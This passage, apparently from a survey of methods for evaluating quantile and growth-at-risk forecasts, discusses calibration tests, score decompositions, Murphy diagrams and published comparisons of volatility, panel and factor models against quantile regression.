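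Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because the regression could always leave the forecasts unchanged (an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1) or give them no weight (a slope of 0). Discrimination divided by uncertainty is the R1 of this regression, 0.20 for A and 0.36 for B. Like any in-sample R1, it makes the forecasts look better than they are. In a holdout of 100 quarters, by the approximation given earlier for useless predictors, a perfectly calibrated 5% forecast would show miscalibration of about 4.5 percent of its score, and a forecast with no information would show discrimination of about 2.2 percent.

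### When scores and calibration tests disagree

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops tests of whether two forecasts have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. The main difficulty is that estimated miscalibration cannot fall below zero, so the estimate behaves differently when the true value is zero. The test therefore rejects equal miscalibration only if the gap between the two forecasts is significant and at least one of them is significantly miscalibrated, which makes it cautious. In simulations with 500 observations, the tests still detected differences more often than the Diebold–Mariano test when the forecasts differed in only one component, although their power fell at extreme quantile levels.

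Their main example is one-day-ahead forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on S&P 500 futures, over 3,617 days from 2008 to the end of 2021. One model predicts volatility from price movements within each day, and a GARCH model uses only daily returns. Both convert volatility into a quantile by assuming normal errors. The third method, historical simulation, takes the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 days. The last column gives the p-value of a calibration test, the quantile Mincer–Zarnowitz regression explained below.

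| Method | Mean score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Share of days with an exceedance | Calibration p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraday volatility | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 | 2.3% | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 | 1.8% | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.3% | 0.321 |

The intraday model has the best score but the worst calibration. Historical simulation has the worst score, 27 percent higher than the intraday model's, yet it is the only method that passes the calibration test. The decomposition explains why. Historical simulation reacts slowly, so its forecasts contain little information about tomorrow's risk, but this also leaves little room for miscalibration. The intraday model's forecasts contain much more information, which outweighs their poor calibration in the score.

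Dimitriadis and Puke see a potentially serious shortcoming in banking regulation, because supervisors judge risk models mainly by their exceedances and could reject the most informative one. A supervisor would still be right to object to a 1% forecast that fails on 2.3% of days, but correcting the intraday model is better than rejecting it. After recalibration it scores 3.75, against 5.04 for historical simulation, although a bank could not have known the exact correction in advance. The assumption of normal errors probably caused much of the problem, since returns have heavier tails. The researchers also estimated the two volatility models only once, on data up to 2007.

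The tests can also detect a difference that the total score hides. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professionals' and consumers' inflation forecasts over 154 quarters, using squared errors. The difference in total score was not significant (p = 0.284), but the professionals' forecasts had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037).

Criteria can disagree even among models that differ only in their assumed error distribution. Rawat, Yadav and Prajapati (2026), in *A Bayesian scale-mixture power-asymmetric model for quantile regression*, compared three such models on daily losses for an Indian bank-stock index, a Brazilian stock index and the rupee, at four levels from 90% to 99%. One had the lowest quantile score in 9 of the 12 cases but passed both of their calibration tests in only 5. Another had the best log score for the whole density in all 12 cases and passed both tests in only 2.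 Markets were calmer in the holdout than in the estimation sample, and the coefficients were fixed, so many of the forecasts were too cautious. (Two of the first model's fits at the 99% level were provisional.)

### Counting exceedances

The simplest calibration check compares the share of exceedances, meaning outcomes below the quantile forecast, with the target τ. Paul Kupiec's test (1995) starts from the hypothesis that each outcome falls below the forecast with probability τ. It rejects this hypothesis if the likelihood of the data is much higher at the observed share than at τ. The table illustrates the test for a 5% quantile, using the usual large-sample critical value and assuming that exceedances are independent.

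| Quarters | Expected exceedances | Counts that pass | Chance of rejecting a correct forecast | Chance of rejecting the forecast of −1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 14% | 32% |
| 80 | 4 | 1 to 8 | 3% | 58% |
| 160 | 8 | 4 to 13 | 7% | 89% |

With ten years of quarterly data, the test rejects any forecast that has no exceedances, even though a correct forecast has none 13 percent of the time. Researchers can fix this by simulating the distribution of the statistic, as Surprenant did, but simulation doesn't add exceedances to the sample. Even with twenty years of data, the test would fail to reject about four times in ten when the actual risk is more than double the stated risk. Passing the test in a short holdout is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

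A calibration check should also count the misses in each tail separately. If 2 percent of outcomes fall below a 90% interval and 8 percent above it, the interval has the right coverage, but both of its ends are wrong because each tail should hold 5 percent. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) makes this point about 95% intervals for financial returns.

### Checking when exceedances occur

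If forecasts use the available information properly, an exceedance in one period should not help to predict another in the next. Suppose exceedances occur in 10 percent of months overall, as the forecast states, but in 30 percent of the months that follow an exceedance. They must then occur in about 8 percent of the other months. A user who trusted the stated 10 percent would underestimate the risk by a factor of three right after an exceedance.

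Peter Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage (1998) has the joint hypothesis that exceedances have the right frequency and that their probability does not depend on whether the previous period had one. In 80 quarters, independent exceedances of a 5% quantile would produce only 0.2 consecutive pairs on average, so a single pair can decide the result. The test also cannot detect dependence that skips a period. The dynamic quantile test of Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli (2004) regresses the exceedance indicator minus τ on a constant, several of its own lags and sometimes the forecast itself, and tests whether all the coefficients are zero. It can detect more kinds of dependence, but requires estimating five or six coefficients from the same few exceedances.

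In the futures data, historical simulation had an exceedance rate of 5.2 percent for the 5% quantile, and the Kupiec test did not reject it (p = 0.70). But the conditional coverage test rejected it (p = 0.006), as did the dynamic quantile test (p < 0.001). When a crisis begins, a quantile of the past 250 days takes weeks or months to adjust, and exceedances accumulate in the meantime.

Both tests need adjusting for forecasts of growth over four quarters, because overlapping outcomes make exceedances cluster even if the forecasts are correct. A researcher can test every fourth outcome, which leaves only 25% of the sample, or use a method that allows for dependence between outcomes up to three quarters apart.

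### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The quantile Mincer–Zarnowitz test uses the same regression as the score decomposition. It estimates

τ-quantile of the outcome = a + b × forecast,

and its hypothesis is that a = 0 and b = 1. Forecasts that satisfy this are autocalibrated, meaning that they are correct given only the information in the forecasts themselves. A user should then take them as they are.

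The coefficients also show how the forecasts are wrong. If a = −1 and b = 0.5, a forecast of −1 should have been −1.5 and a forecast of −4 should have been −3, so the forecaster understates risk in calm times and exaggerates it in turbulent ones. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, found this pattern in GARCH forecasts of the low quantiles of S&P 500 returns.

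The test is unreliable in small samples because its regression has to estimate a tail quantile. With 80 quarters and τ = 0.05, only four exceedances are expected, and the regression has two coefficients to estimate. According to simulations that Surprenant cites, the test then rejects correct forecasts too often. It can also fail to reject miscalibrated forecasts that barely move, such as the historical quantile, because they provide little evidence about the slope. Adding other variables known at the forecast origin, whose coefficients should be zero, can make the test stricter, but each one requires more data.

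### Checking many levels at once

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that a density forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If growth comes in at the forecast's 30% quantile, the PIT is 0.30. The check is whether the PITs are uniform, with 5 percent of them below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. *Vulnerable Growth* applied it to growth-at-risk by plotting the cumulative distribution of the PITs against a 45-degree line, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. Each point on the curve is the exceedance rate at one quantile level.

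The PIT plot is less informative about the tail than it looks. In 80 independent quarters, the height of the curve at 0.05 has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a curve anywhere between zero and nearly 10 percent is compatible with calibration. A curve close to the line also doesn't show that the forecasts are well timed, since a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution will produce one. Researchers should therefore also check one-step-ahead PITs for correlation over time. PITs require a complete distribution, and *Bet on Features* (2026) notes that quantile forecasts alone do not provide one. For a quantile regression, the plot therefore partly tests the density that the researcher fitted afterwards.

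Fosten and colleagues designed a joint test for forecasts at several quantile levels and horizons, which avoids the false findings that come from running dozens of separate tests. The null hypothesis is that the Mincer–Zarnowitz intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 for every combination of level and horizon. The test statistic is the sum of the squared deviations from those values, multiplied by the number of periods. Its critical values come from resampling blocks of consecutive periods.

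The calibration test was applied to quantile regressions with the NFCI for four monthly US series, at the 10%, 25% and 50% levels and horizons of 1 to 12 months. The p-value for all four series together was 0.067. The forecasts clearly failed for core consumer prices (p below 0.001), were borderline for overall consumer prices (0.099), and passed for industrial production (0.222) and employment (0.308). These results are mildly reassuring for the growth-at-risk approach, but the holdout had only 216 months, so only about 22 exceedances were expected at the 10% level, and the test did not include the 5% level.

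The joint test assumes that the holdout is small enough relative to the estimation sample for estimation error to be negligible. In this application, the holdout was as long as the first estimation sample. The test also does not divide the deviations by their standard errors, so noisy coefficients, such as those for extreme quantiles, contribute more to the statistic even if the forecasts are correct. In the S&P 500 application, the 1% level contributed about two and a half times as much as the 5% level, and some of that gap may be noise.

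One can also rank models by calibration instead of the quantile score. In *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023) estimated the probability of an exceedance in each period, given the predictors of all the models, and averaged a loss on that probability's distance from τ. They argue that this suits growth-at-risk because policymakers fix the probability in advance. No rival beat the regression with the NFCI on quarterly GDP growth. Some rivals beat it on monthly industrial production one quarter ahead, which they attribute to the test's greater power in larger samples.

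### Good relative scores with clustered exceedances

Surprenant's Bank of Canada study applied both kinds of evaluation to the same forecasts of 112 monthly US series, with a holdout of 510 months and horizons of 1 to 12 months. Surprenant compared the quantile regressions with the three volatility models using a CRPS weighted towards both tails, and counted a win or a loss only if the difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

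The quantile regressions outperformed the constant-variance model for 25 to 50 percent of the series, depending on the horizon, the GARCH model for about 25 percent, and the stochastic volatility model for about 10 percent. They did worse than the GARCH and stochastic volatility models for around 18 percent of the series one month ahead, and less often at longer horizons. Many of the significant gains exceeded 10 percent, and they were most common for labour-market series and for interest and exchange rates. Price series accounted for most of the losses. In recession months the models were statistically indistinguishable in 75 to 85 percent of cases, so recessions did not drive the gains.

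The calibration results were much less favourable. Between half and three-quarters of the 5% and 95% quantile forecasts failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, with more failures at longer horizons. Surprenant also checked how often outcomes fell outside the quantile regressions' one-month-ahead 5–95% interval. The frequency was acceptable for almost half of the series, but the test of conditional coverage rejected for more than 90 percent. So for roughly 40 percent of the series, about the right number of outcomes fell outside the interval, but they came in clusters.

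A small sample does not explain this failure, because 510 months should contain about 51 outcomes outside a 90% interval. With that many, the test can also detect fairly mild clustering, so the rejection rate alone does not show how badly a user would have been misled. Surprenant incorrectly describes the interval test as equivalent to testing both 5% tails jointly, because errors in the two tails can offset each other in the interval test. The volatility models did not undergo the same calibration tests, so their calibration may have been better or worse.

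A further experiment shows that the relative score reveals little about calibration. Surprenant added factors, which summarise the movements of all 112 series, to the quantile regressions. The tail scores with and without them were statistically indistinguishable in 85 to 90 percent of cases, and most changed by less than 5 percent. Yet factors designed to capture tail movements made the forecasts pass both coverage tests more often. Surprenant concludes that the models are adequate tools for modelling macroeconomic risk. That is too generous if the stated probability has to hold next month, though it is fair for choosing among these models.

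### Correcting the forecasts

If a forecast fails because it is consistently too high or too low, a simple correction can help. Bogani, Fontana and colleagues (*Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk*, 2024) used conformal prediction, which measures past errors on data the model was not fitted to. For a 5% quantile, they fitted the regression on one part of the estimation sample and computed the forecast minus the outcome in the other part. They then subtracted roughly the 95% quantile of those differences from each new forecast. For US growth, this brought exceedance rates closer to their targets at horizons of one quarter and one year.

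The method guarantees an exceedance probability of at most 5% only if the order of the observations does not matter, and in economic data it does. By the formula in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, the second part also needs at least 19 observations for a 5% quantile and at least 99 for a 1% quantile, or nearly 25 years of quarterly outcomes. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast cannot improve their timing, so clusters of exceedances are likely to remain. Bogani and colleagues state that they do not focus on accuracy. A researcher who recalibrates a model should therefore score the corrected forecasts again, using only corrections that were available at each forecast origin.

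### Rankings that depend on the scoring function

The quantile score belongs, as mentioned earlier, to a family of consistent scoring functions. Under mild conditions, all of them have the form

S(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (g(q) − g(y)),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and g is any increasing function. Setting g(x) = x gives the quantile score. A function g that is steeper at low values gives more weight to differences between forecasts there.

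The true quantile has the lowest expected score whatever g is, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on g. The table again uses the standard normal outcome and the two forecasts that tied on the quantile score.

| g(x) | Forecast −1.20 | Forecast −2.23 | True quantile, −1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (quantile score) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| eˣ (steeper at high values) | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
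| −e⁻ˣ (steeper at low values) | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.345 |

The more cautious forecast wins with the second function and loses with the third. Such reversals can happen even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated given what they know. One may be good at recognising unusually safe periods and the other at recognising dangerous ones, so their ranking will depend on how much weight g gives to each kind of period. The ranking is certain to be the same for every g if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and uses all of it correctly. Real comparisons rarely meet that condition, because every model is somewhat misspecified and has estimated coefficients.

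A Murphy diagram shows whether the choice of g matters. It relies on an elementary score for each threshold θ:

- 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below θ and the forecast is above it;
- τ if the forecast is at or below θ and the outcome is above it;
- 0 otherwise.

An elementary score measures the loss from a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a central bank takes precautions whenever its forecast of the 5% quantile of growth is at or below zero. The elementary score at the threshold θ = 0 is then 0.95 if a slump comes and the bank did not prepare, and 0.05 if the bank prepared and no slump came. Every consistent scoring function for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores over thresholds, and the quantile score weights all thresholds equally.

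The diagram plots each model's mean elementary score against θ. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proved that one forecast is at least as good as another under every consistent scoring function exactly when its expected elementary score is no higher at any threshold. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall. For the forecasts of −1.20 and −2.23, the curves differ only between them and cross at −1.645. The first forecast is better below the crossing and the second is better above it. In a short holdout, a few exceedances can make the curves cross by chance, so a small crossing does not prove that the true ranking depends on g.

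If the curves cross, the user's costs should determine the choice. The quantile score is appropriate when costs are proportional to the size of the miss and the costs of overprediction and underprediction are in the ratio that τ implies. For a bank that sets its capital by a 5% quantile forecast, this means that each unit of unneeded capital costs 1 and each unit of uncovered loss costs 19, so its total cost is 20 times its total quantile score. A user who acts at a single threshold should look at the elementary score there, and one for whom deep slumps are disproportionately costly could choose a g that is steeper at low values.

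Without such knowledge, the quantile score is a sensible default, partly because it gives a one-point difference between forecasts the same weight at every level of growth. Changing the units also leaves the ratios between scores unchanged. With g(x) = eˣ, measuring growth in quarterly instead of annualised rates would change the weights and could reverse the ranking of the forecasts.

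## What comparisons against quantile regression have found

For GDP growth, models of changing volatility have mostly matched quantile regression in the tails without clearly beating it. Gains over quantile regression have been larger for models that pool data across countries and for forecasts of US inflation, but in both cases the benchmark was probably easier to beat.

### Volatility models for growth

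Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared out-of-sample forecasts for 24 OECD countries. Their quantile regressions used several proposed measures of downside risk, including the NFCI. The main rival was GARCH(1,1), which updates the variance of growth each quarter:

variance(t) = ω + α × shock(t − 1)² + β × variance(t − 1).

GARCH and quantile regression performed similarly, and if anything GARCH was more accurate. In a GARCH model, a large shock raises the forecast variance, which then declines gradually. Iseringhausen (2021), in *A time-varying skewness model for Growth-at-Risk*, points out that the GARCH forecasts used only past growth.

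Such a tie may occur because financial indicators add little information about tail risk beyond what recent growth provides. Alternatively, the indicators may be informative, but estimation noise in the regression cancels the benefit. GARCH is less affected by this noise because it uses all the observations to estimate only three variance parameters and derives every quantile from them.

Carriero and colleagues gave the volatility model the same financial information in their work on Bayesian vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Their model had five quarterly US variables (GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the NFCI) and volatility that drifts over time. They compared it with the quantile regression from *Vulnerable Growth* at horizons of one and four quarters, using the quantile score and the quantile-weighted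 CRPS, and found little difference between the two for growth, unemployment or inflation. A second version, in which volatility also affects the mean and the forecast distribution can be skewed, was about as accurate as the first, symmetric version.

The tie depended on the financial indicator. With a measure of turbulence in financial markets in place of the NFCI, the vector autoregressions forecast tail risks better than quantile regression did. This result may be closer to what a forecaster would have experienced in 2006, before the NFCI became the standard predictor, but it comes from only one alternative indicator.

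Carriero and colleagues previously found that regressions with changing volatility were more accurate than quantile regressions in forecasts of the current quarter made from a wider set of indicators.

### Adding skewness

A symmetric distribution can reproduce much of the movement in the 5% quantile of growth, but Iseringhausen asked whether financial conditions also change the distribution's shape. In this model, the log-variance of growth follows a random walk, and the shocks come from a fat-tailed distribution with an asymmetry parameter δ:

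δ(t) = φ × δ(t − 1) + β × financial conditions(t) + constant + noise.

A negative δ gives the distribution a long left tail. Each country has its own equation for average growth and its own volatility path, but all countries share β, φ and the parameter that controls how fast volatility can change.

Iseringhausen estimated the model on 11 OECD countries from 1973 to 2019. On average, it forecast downside risk better than quantile regression and a GARCH model, mainly up to two quarters ahead. It also forecast upside risk better on average, at all horizons up to four quarters. The sample ends before the pandemic, so the gains are not due to 2020. Adding the term spread, house prices or a measure of economic and policy uncertainty improved the forecasts little or not at all.

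These gains may not come from modeling skewness. The model also pools parameters across countries and lets volatility move independently of past shocks, and either feature could improve the forecasts. Evidence from other US studies is mixed. According to Iseringhausen, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2020) could not precisely estimate anything about the growth distribution beyond its mean, while Delle Monache and colleagues (2020) found that both volatility and skewness vary significantly.

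### Pooling countries

In *Investigating growth at risk using a multicountry nonparametric quantile factor model*, Clark, Huber and colleagues (2024) allowed growth to respond nonlinearly to its predictors. At each quantile level, their model adds a linear regression to a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree divides the data by simple rules, such as whether financial conditions are above a threshold. A common factor summarises what is happening in all the countries at that quantile level, and a prior distribution lets data from other countries inform each country's coefficients.

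In recursive forecasts, this approach commonly improved on a parametric quantile regression for each country, with larger gains in the tails than near the centre. Clark and colleagues, who use a panel of 11 advanced economies, note that a panel increases the number of tail observations. Reduced estimation noise could explain the larger gains in the tails, since that noise is greatest there, but so could trees that capture an unusually strong response to financial stress.

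*Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* has the largest gain, with an average ratio of 0.663 across all levels from 1% to 10% for 33 countries, one quarter ahead. The benchmark was a separate quantile regression for each country on current growth, inflation, the change in the real exchange rate and four temperature variables, with eight coefficients including the intercept. The benchmark did not include the NFCI or any other index of financial conditions, so the result is not a gain over the standard growth-at-risk regression.

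The first estimation window had only 82 quarters. The table compares the published ratios with a rough estimate of how far estimation noise alone could lower them. This estimate, in the last column, is the expected ratio for a forecaster who used the same regression but knew its true coefficients. It is calculated with the earlier approximation, assuming normal errors.

| Level | Expected outcomes below the quantile, first window | Expected outcomes below the quantile, holdout, per country | Average ratio | Ratio from removing noise alone |
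|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The gains grow towards the extreme tail, but so would the noise. The approximation probably understates the noise at the 1% level. With fewer than 100 observations, a quantile regression fitted at that level has no outcomes below its line, and with eight coefficients it normally passes through eight of the observations. Its forecasts are then little more than an extrapolation from the worst quarters in the sample.

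Reduced noise explains only part of the panel model's gain. Most of the gain came with a common time effect, which moves every quantile of every country's growth by the same amount in a given quarter. In a robustness check, the full model had about 30 percent less tail loss than the same model without this effect. Dividing the two published ratios for each country gives the score of the model without the effect relative to the separate regressions. At the 5% level, this relative score averages 0.96, and the model without the effect did worse than the separate regression in ten countries, including the United States. Pooling the coefficients therefore reduced the loss by only about 4 percent, perhaps because it introduced bias as it removed noise.

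The paper attributes the whole gain to the panel structure, because both models use the same temperature variables. But the common effect has two predictors that the separate regressions lack, the oil price and a global interest rate. Some of the gain may therefore come from them, and adding them to the separate regressions would show how much.

The evidence for individual countries is weak. Spain's ratio is 0.08 at the 1% level and 1.13 at the 5% level, while Australia's is 2.05 and 0.84. Differences this large between neighbouring levels suggest that one or two very poor forecasts dominate some of the averages. The holdout includes the pandemic, and a regression that uses last quarter's growth as a predictor can forecast very badly in the quarter after a collapse. None of the paper's three robustness checks leaves out 2020. All 33 countries have a tail ratio below 1, but they went through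 the same global recessions, so their results are far from independent. For the United States, the ratio at the 5% level is 0.91, a much smaller gain than the panel average.

### One model for 116 US series

*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* models 116 monthly US series using seven unobserved factors and a separate component for each series. A factor's level and volatility can move together, which lets one tail of a series vary more than the other. The benchmark was a quantile regression of each series on its own current value and the NFCI, with a skewed-t distribution fitted to four quantiles. The score was a quantile-weighted CRPS for the tail of most concern.

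The main comparison covers all 116 series but is entirely in-sample. The factor model's ratio was at or below 1 for 80 of them.

| Group | Tail and horizon | Series | Ratio at or below 1 | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Lower, 12 months | 60 | 32 | 3 | 3 |
| Inflation | Upper, 12 months | 24 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Financial | Upper, 3 months | 32 | 26 | 8 | 1 |

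There are as many significant losses as gains for growth. The gains are large for inflation, with a score ratio of 0.83 for overall consumer prices and 0.63 for services. The worst ratio in the study is 1.72, for the one-year Treasury rate.

In-sample scores can favour either model, because each has an advantage that a forecaster working in real time would lack. Quantile regression coefficients minimise almost the same loss as the score, on the same data. The factor model estimates each month's factors and volatilities from the full sample, so its volatility for August 2008 can reflect the shocks of the following months.

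The paper also reports recursive forecasts from 2007 to 2019, but only for four series. The table gives both kinds of ratio for the tail of most concern. The excess bond premium is the part of corporate bond spreads that expected defaults do not explain.

| Series | Horizon | In-sample | Recursive, all | Made by June 2009 | Made later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 3 months | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
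| Industrial production | 12 months | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Consumption | 3 months | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Consumption | 12 months | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Inflation | 12 months | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Excess bond premium | 3 months | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.07 |

The recursive results broadly support the in-sample results for these series, and the gain for inflation is larger than it was in sample. They cover only one of the 24 price series, so they cannot confirm the counts of 80 and 22.

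The 12-month growth results depend heavily on the financial crisis. The ratios imply that 11 of the 49 forecasts, those made by June 2009, produced roughly 55 percent of the benchmark's loss. Quantile regression did better on those forecasts, probably because it responds directly to the NFCI. The factor model did better afterwards, in a decade without a US recession. Without a recession, less cautious forecasts of a low quantile usually score better, so the later ratio of 0.80 is not evidence that the factor model would give better warning of a slump.

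In the calibration check, which was also in-sample, the factor model's tails were too wide for some series. The share of outcomes below the 5% quantile was statistically compatible with 5 percent for 51 of the 60 growth series, and the same was true of the upper tail for 17 of the 24 inflation series. For the other series in both groups, outcomes fell in the tail less often than the model implied. For most of the stock-return series, only 1 or 2 percent of outcomes exceeded the 95% quantile.

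For the price index for household services, the factor model scored much better than the benchmark, with a ratio of 0.62, one of the best in the study. But its coverage was poor. Inflation exceeded the model's 95% quantile in fewer than 1 percent of months, when about 5 percent would be expected, so a user relying on that quantile would have prepared for high inflation far too often.

### Explaining the differences

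The six studies differ in more than the model they propose.

| Study | Candidate | Quantile regression benchmark | Outcomes | Tail result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlees and Souza | GARCH(1,1) | Several risk measures, including the NFCI | GDP growth, 24 OECD countries | Similar, GARCH slightly better if anything |
| Carriero and colleagues | Vector autoregression with changing volatility | Own current value and NFCI | US growth, unemployment and inflation, 1 and 4 quarters ahead | Similar |
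| Iseringhausen | Changing volatility and skewness, partly pooled | Quantile regression, alongside GARCH | GDP growth, 11 OECD countries, up to 4 quarters ahead | Better on average, mainly at short horizons for downside risk |
| Clark and colleagues | Regression trees with pooling | Parametric, one country at a time | GDP growth, 11 advanced economies | Commonly better, more so in the tails |
| *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* | Pooled quantile regression with a common effect | One country at a time, eight coefficients | GDP growth, 33 countries, 1 quarter ahead | 34 percent less loss |
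| *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* | Factor model | Own current value and NFCI | 116 US series, 3 and 12 months ahead | Equal for growth, better for inflation |

The two 2026 papers also differ in how much evidence they have for each series.

| Comparison | Forecasts per series | Expected outcomes beyond a 5% quantile | Significance test | Dependence on one crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 95 | 4.8 | None | Not checked, and the holdout includes 2008 and 2020 |
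| Factor model, in-sample, 12 months | 558, overlapping | 28 | Diebold–Mariano | Similar in recessions for four series |
| Factor model, recursive, 12 months | 49, overlapping | 2.5 | None | Growth ratios change sides after June 2009 |

The studies probably disagree about the size of the gain mostly because they used different benchmarks. When the benchmark was a regression with few coefficients and the NFCI, the candidates roughly matched it for growth a year ahead. The 34 percent gain was over a regression with eight coefficients and no financial index. Nobody has compared the climate panel and the vector autoregression on the same outcomes, so these results don't show that the panel forecasts US growth-at-risk better.

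Pooling is the other main difference. Every study in the table that pools countries reports a gain, so other countries' data probably help to forecast a country's growth tail. The studies do not agree on why, since each combined pooling with skewness, regression trees or a common effect. A single-country regression with shrinkage would be a useful further benchmark, because it would show how much of the gain needs foreign data and how much comes from steadier coefficients.

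In several studies, the advantage over quantile regression in forecasting downside risk to growth is greatest in the near term. Iseringhausen's model shows this pattern, as do both the in-sample and the recursive results for industrial production and consumption in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*. Surprenant's quantile regressions also did worse than volatility models most often one month ahead. This is probably because this quarter's volatility predicts the next quarter's well but predicts volatility a year later poorly.

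Inflation is a more promising case for replacing the standard regression, at least in monthly data. Quantile regression was also weak on inflation in Surprenant's study and in the Cleveland Fed comparison of shrinkage methods. The benchmark in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* forecasts the following year's inflation from a single month's, which is a noisy measure of the trend, while the factor model uses several months of data on many prices. A quantile regression on average inflation over the past year, or on a slow-moving trend like Pfarrhofer's, would be a harder test. Carriero and colleagues used quarterly inflation, which is less noisy, and found no clear difference.

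Several other findings each rest on a single design. Only one study has found that vector autoregressions score better when market turbulence replaces the NFCI, and the short-horizon downside gains from Iseringhausen's skewness model come from one panel. The 34 percent reduction in tail loss rests on one set of countries, one horizon and one benchmark. Repeating that comparison without the pandemic quarters, and with financial conditions, the oil price and the global interest rate in every country's regression, would address its main weaknesses.
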